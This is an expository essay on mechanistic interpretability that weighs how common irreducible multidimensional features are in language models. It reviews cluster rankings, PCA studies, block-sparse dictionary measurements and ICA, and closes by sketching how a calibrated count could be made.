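The last row shows how much a short summary can lose. According to the summary of Feucht and colleagues' work in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Llama adds months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers in a circuit of 28 neurons. But Llama did much better than chance with those neurons switched off. The summary also leaves out the step before layer 18 that turns June into a 6, and how that step works is still unknown.

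## How common irreducible multidimensional features are

Language models represent weekdays, months, numbers and character counts in shapes that need more than one dimension, but these few examples are weak evidence about the thousands of other features in a model. How common multidimensional features are also depends on whether one counts the features themselves, the tokens they are active on, or their effect on the model's output. A weekday plane is one entry in a list of features and is active on a small share of tokens, yet it can determine the model's answer to a calendar question. So far researchers have ranked candidates, collected examples and measured the size of blocks, but none of these methods gives the percentage of features that are irreducibly multidimensional.

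### A ranking of clusters in GPT-2

The closest thing to a count of these features is a ranking by Engels and colleagues. They grouped GPT-2's autoencoder atoms into 1,000 clusters and scored each cluster by multiplying its separability index by one minus its mixture index. A cluster scores high only if its points are neither separable nor a mixture. In idealized cases, a uniform circle would score about 1.95, two mutually exclusive features at most 0.5, and a Gaussian cloud 0.

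The weekday cluster ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th, and the months 28th. If the order were random, the chance of three given clusters all ranking in the top 28 would be about 1 in 50,000, so the scores carry some real signal.

The ranking doesn't establish how many clusters are irreducible features. Engels and colleagues also tried a second scoring, which ranked the clusters on each index separately and gave each cluster the better of its two ranks. Weekdays then came 8th, years 12th and months 105th. A cutoff low enough to capture all three circles would include 28 clusters under the first scoring and 105 under the second, or 2.8% and 10.5% of the total. Nobody has shown that the other clusters above either cutoff are irreducible features. The total is also arbitrary, because the researchers chose it in advance.

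Engels and colleagues gave four possible reasons for finding so few other interpretable multidimensional features:

- They may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters.
- Most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions.
- The clustering may not be powerful enough to find some of them.
- There may not be many.

Later work makes the second and third reasons more plausible. The number helix in GPT-J spans eight dimensions and the representation of character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku spans about six. A score averaged over single planes can easily underrate such shapes. Bhalla and colleagues searched for groups of atoms by joint activity instead of direction, and found groups for temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B. None of this rules out the fourth reason, since the full list of features could be short even if a method missed several of them.

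### Quantities varied on purpose

Bhalla and colleagues make the strongest opposing claim, that curved low-dimensional shapes are "ubiquitous" in language models. Their evidence comes from nine quantities at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For six of them, they filled a template such as "They are 40 years old" with many values. For the other three, formality, sentence length and political bias, they used collections of texts that vary in that quantity. They then applied PCA to the last token's activation vectors.

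| Quantity | Number of inputs | Shape, as they describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | about 900 | paraboloid |
| Days of the week | 420 | circle |
| Years | 199 | helix |
| Places | about 4,000 | hierarchical tree |
| Temperature | 150 | line |
| Age | 99 | line |
| Formality | 1,000 | line |
| Sentence length | 5,000 | line |
| Political bias | varies | one-dimensional and continuous |

Six of the nine have an intrinsic dimension of one and don't form a loop. Bhalla and colleagues describe five of these six, all except the years, as lines or as one-dimensional. These five are the weakest cases for a multidimensional unit, though they aren't necessarily single directions, because a line can bend through several dimensions.

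The choice of inputs creates a selection effect. If only the temperature changes in a fixed template, it causes nearly all the variation between activation vectors, and PCA shows the directions of greatest variation. Similar temperatures probably produce similar vectors, so the points will trace a path regardless of which units the model uses.

Suppose a model has three separate features for "cold", "mild" and "hot", each with its own perpendicular direction. As the temperature rises, "cold" fades from 1 to 0 while "mild" grows from 0 to 1, and then "mild" fades while "hot" grows. The three strengths always add up to 1, so the path lies in a plane, where it forms a V. With more features and smoother transitions, it would look like a curve. But "hot" is zero along the first arm of the V, so if the temperatures are spread evenly, the mixture index is at least 0.5, which makes the V reducible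 by the definition of Engels and colleagues.

Bhalla and colleagues also intervened on five of the quantities. They divided the values into bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and moved the activation vector in small steps from one average to the next. In the temperature prompt, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the model uses what lies along the path. The same intervention would also work on the V, though, so it doesn't show that the path is one feature.

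The researchers also didn't choose features at random. They picked quantities that vary continuously or have an obvious structure, while a random sample of what a model represents would include many names, topics and phrases without either property. Modell has the same limit, because its probe needs a quantity chosen in advance. Such studies can show how a model stores time or place, but not what fraction of its features are similar.

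### How many dimensions a block uses

Trained blocks avoid this selection effect, because nobody chooses the concepts. Fel and colleagues trained block-sparse dictionaries on the vision model DINOv3 and measured how many of its allotted dimensions each block used. Their main measure was the stable rank. For a matrix M it is

‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂²

which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. If M lists a block's coordinates, one row per token and centred on their average, the stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the widest direction. It is 1 if all the points lie on a line, and 16 if they spread equally in 16 dimensions.

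The average stable rank settled between two and four, even when blocks could use up to 16 dimensions. Fel and colleagues conclude that features in DINOv3 are on average roughly three-dimensional, and suggest that this may come from the visual and spatial nature of the model's tasks. The number is therefore a poor guide to the dimensionality of features in language models.

It also depends on the measure. Fel and colleagues computed two others that give more weight to directions with little variance. The participation ratio is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the directions' squared variances. The effective rank is e^H, where H is the entropy of the directions' shares of the total variance. Two artificial 16-dimensional blocks show how far the measures can diverge.

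| Variances in the 16 directions | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of 1, thirteen of 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One of 1, fifteen of 0.133 | 3 | 7.1 | 11.5 |

The real blocks are closer to the second row. With 16 dimensions available, the effective rank was roughly 10 for the Vanilla and Grassmannian designs and under 3 for the Group Lasso design. "About three dimensions" fairly describes where most of the variance lies, but many blocks also use their other dimensions a little.

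Place names in Llama 2 7B raise a similar problem. Modell kept 32 functions of location for interpretation, but only three were much easier to predict than the rest, so the model's representation of location has three dimensions or several dozen, depending on the cutoff.

### One feature or three in the same block

Even a block that uses exactly three dimensions may not hold one three-dimensional feature. Its points could cover the surface of a sphere evenly, form a round Gaussian cloud, or lie along three perpendicular axes, one for each of three mutually exclusive features, with strengths spread evenly on both sides of zero. The stable rank is 3 in all three cases, but only the sphere is irreducible. The cloud is separable, and the three axes are a mixture.

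The InceptionV1 curve block shows that the intrinsic dimension can be lower than the stable rank. The block represents one quantity, the orientation of a curve. Its first harmonic holds 59% of the variance, and if that is split evenly between two directions, the stable rank is 1/0.295, or about 3.4.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) trained the Grassmannian design with three-dimensional blocks on artificial data with 128 known features, half of them straight lines. Some blocks merged features, and some split them. Some blocks held up to three unrelated lines, and a block with three would look three-dimensional although every feature in it has one dimension.

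Other features were split across two blocks, usually nearly perpendicular to each other, even when there were as many blocks as features. Each feature fitted into a single block in at least one of ten training runs that differed only in their random initialization, so the splits were due to chance in training. A modified selection rule, which makes overlapping blocks compete until only one represents the feature, raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. In dictionaries for DINOv3 and the vision model CLIP, most of the tested features were also split, and the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

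Merging separate features into one block makes their dimension look too high, and splitting one feature across several blocks makes its dimension look too low. So neither the number of blocks nor their average rank is a reliable measure of how common irreducible multidimensional features are.

A dictionary with blocks of several sizes could in principle be used to count features of each dimension, if lines went to one-dimensional blocks and circles to two-dimensional ones. The same study tried this with 128 one-dimensional blocks, 38 two-dimensional blocks and 90 three-dimensional blocks. The three-dimensional blocks tended to have greater lengths, so they were selected more often and took most of the lines. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's dimension reversed the bias, and the one-dimensional blocks were then selected too often. The correct assignment would have had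 a lower loss than equal-sized blocks, but training never reached it because moving a feature to another block initially raises the loss.

### The case for single directions

Many concepts vary only in strength. One number can record how formal a passage is, or whether it mentions food. Evidence from language models mostly fits this picture. In GPT-2, small blocks reconstructed activations better than large ones, and Michaud and colleagues found few of the near-duplicate atoms that curved features could produce. Single atoms also scored higher than blocks on automatic labelling, although that test does not account for positions inside a block.

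Interpretable directions can also be found without training a dictionary. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) used independent component analysis (ICA), the one-dimensional case of independent subspace analysis. ICA whitens the activations, then searches for a rotation whose coordinates have distributions as unlike a bell curve as possible. This can find interpretable directions because their values tend to be close to zero on most tokens and large on a few, whereas a random direction mixes many features and tends to have values that follow a bell curve.

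Earlier attempts at this often failed on language models, partly because a few tokens have extremely long activation vectors. Liu and Han scaled every vector to length one and accepted a layer's solution once 95% of its components had settled. With a million activation vectors per layer, the number of GPT-2 layers with an accepted solution rose from 2 to 10 out of 12. By comparison, training a single Gemma Scope autoencoder took 4 to 16 billion tokens.

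Liu and Han applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. People who inspected the components found some that respond to word forms, local grammar, phrase templates and topics. ICA was competitive with public sparse autoencoders at predicting labelled concepts from a few components. It outperformed them on a test of whether changing a few components affects one concept and leaves others alone, as long as the number of components was small to medium. Liu and Han present ICA as a first step that takes little compute and complements sparse autoencoders. ICA can return at most as many components as the model has dimensions, 768 in GPT-2 Small, so it can't list all the features held in superposition.

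The result shows that single directions are useful, which is a weaker claim than that features are one-dimensional. Weekdays are rare in text, so the activation along any direction in a weekday plane is near zero on most tokens, and the direction counts as selective. On an evenly filled circle, all of these directions are equally selective, so ICA would have no basis for choosing one pair of axes over another. It could still return a pair, and someone might reasonably label one of the axes "Monday rather than Thursday or Friday". To find out whether two components belong together, a researcher would have to check whether they remain dependent after ICA, which is the question independent subspace analysis addresses.

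Most of a language model's features are therefore probably single directions. The fraction of the model's computation that depends on multidimensional features could be larger than the fraction of features that are multidimensional, since numbers and positions matter in a lot of text.

### The missing count

A limited search in early December 2026 found no study that applies an irreducibility test to the blocks of a current large language model and counts how many pass. In May 2026, Modell described isolating multidimensional representations as relatively unexplored and knew of only one proposed method, the clustering by Engels and colleagues. The block dictionaries that Dalili and Mahdavi trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B would be a natural place to start such a count.

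The test would need calibration, because false positives can easily outnumber rare features. Suppose 1% of the 4,096 blocks in the GPT-2 dictionary, or 41 blocks, hold an irreducible feature. If the test finds all of them but also passes 5% of the others, it adds 203 false positives, and only about one in six of the passing blocks holds an irreducible feature. Researchers could measure the false positive rate by training the same kind of dictionary on artificial activations made only of single directions and counting how many blocks pass. They would also have to rejoin split features before testing, and report both the share of blocks that pass and the share of tokens on which those blocks are active.
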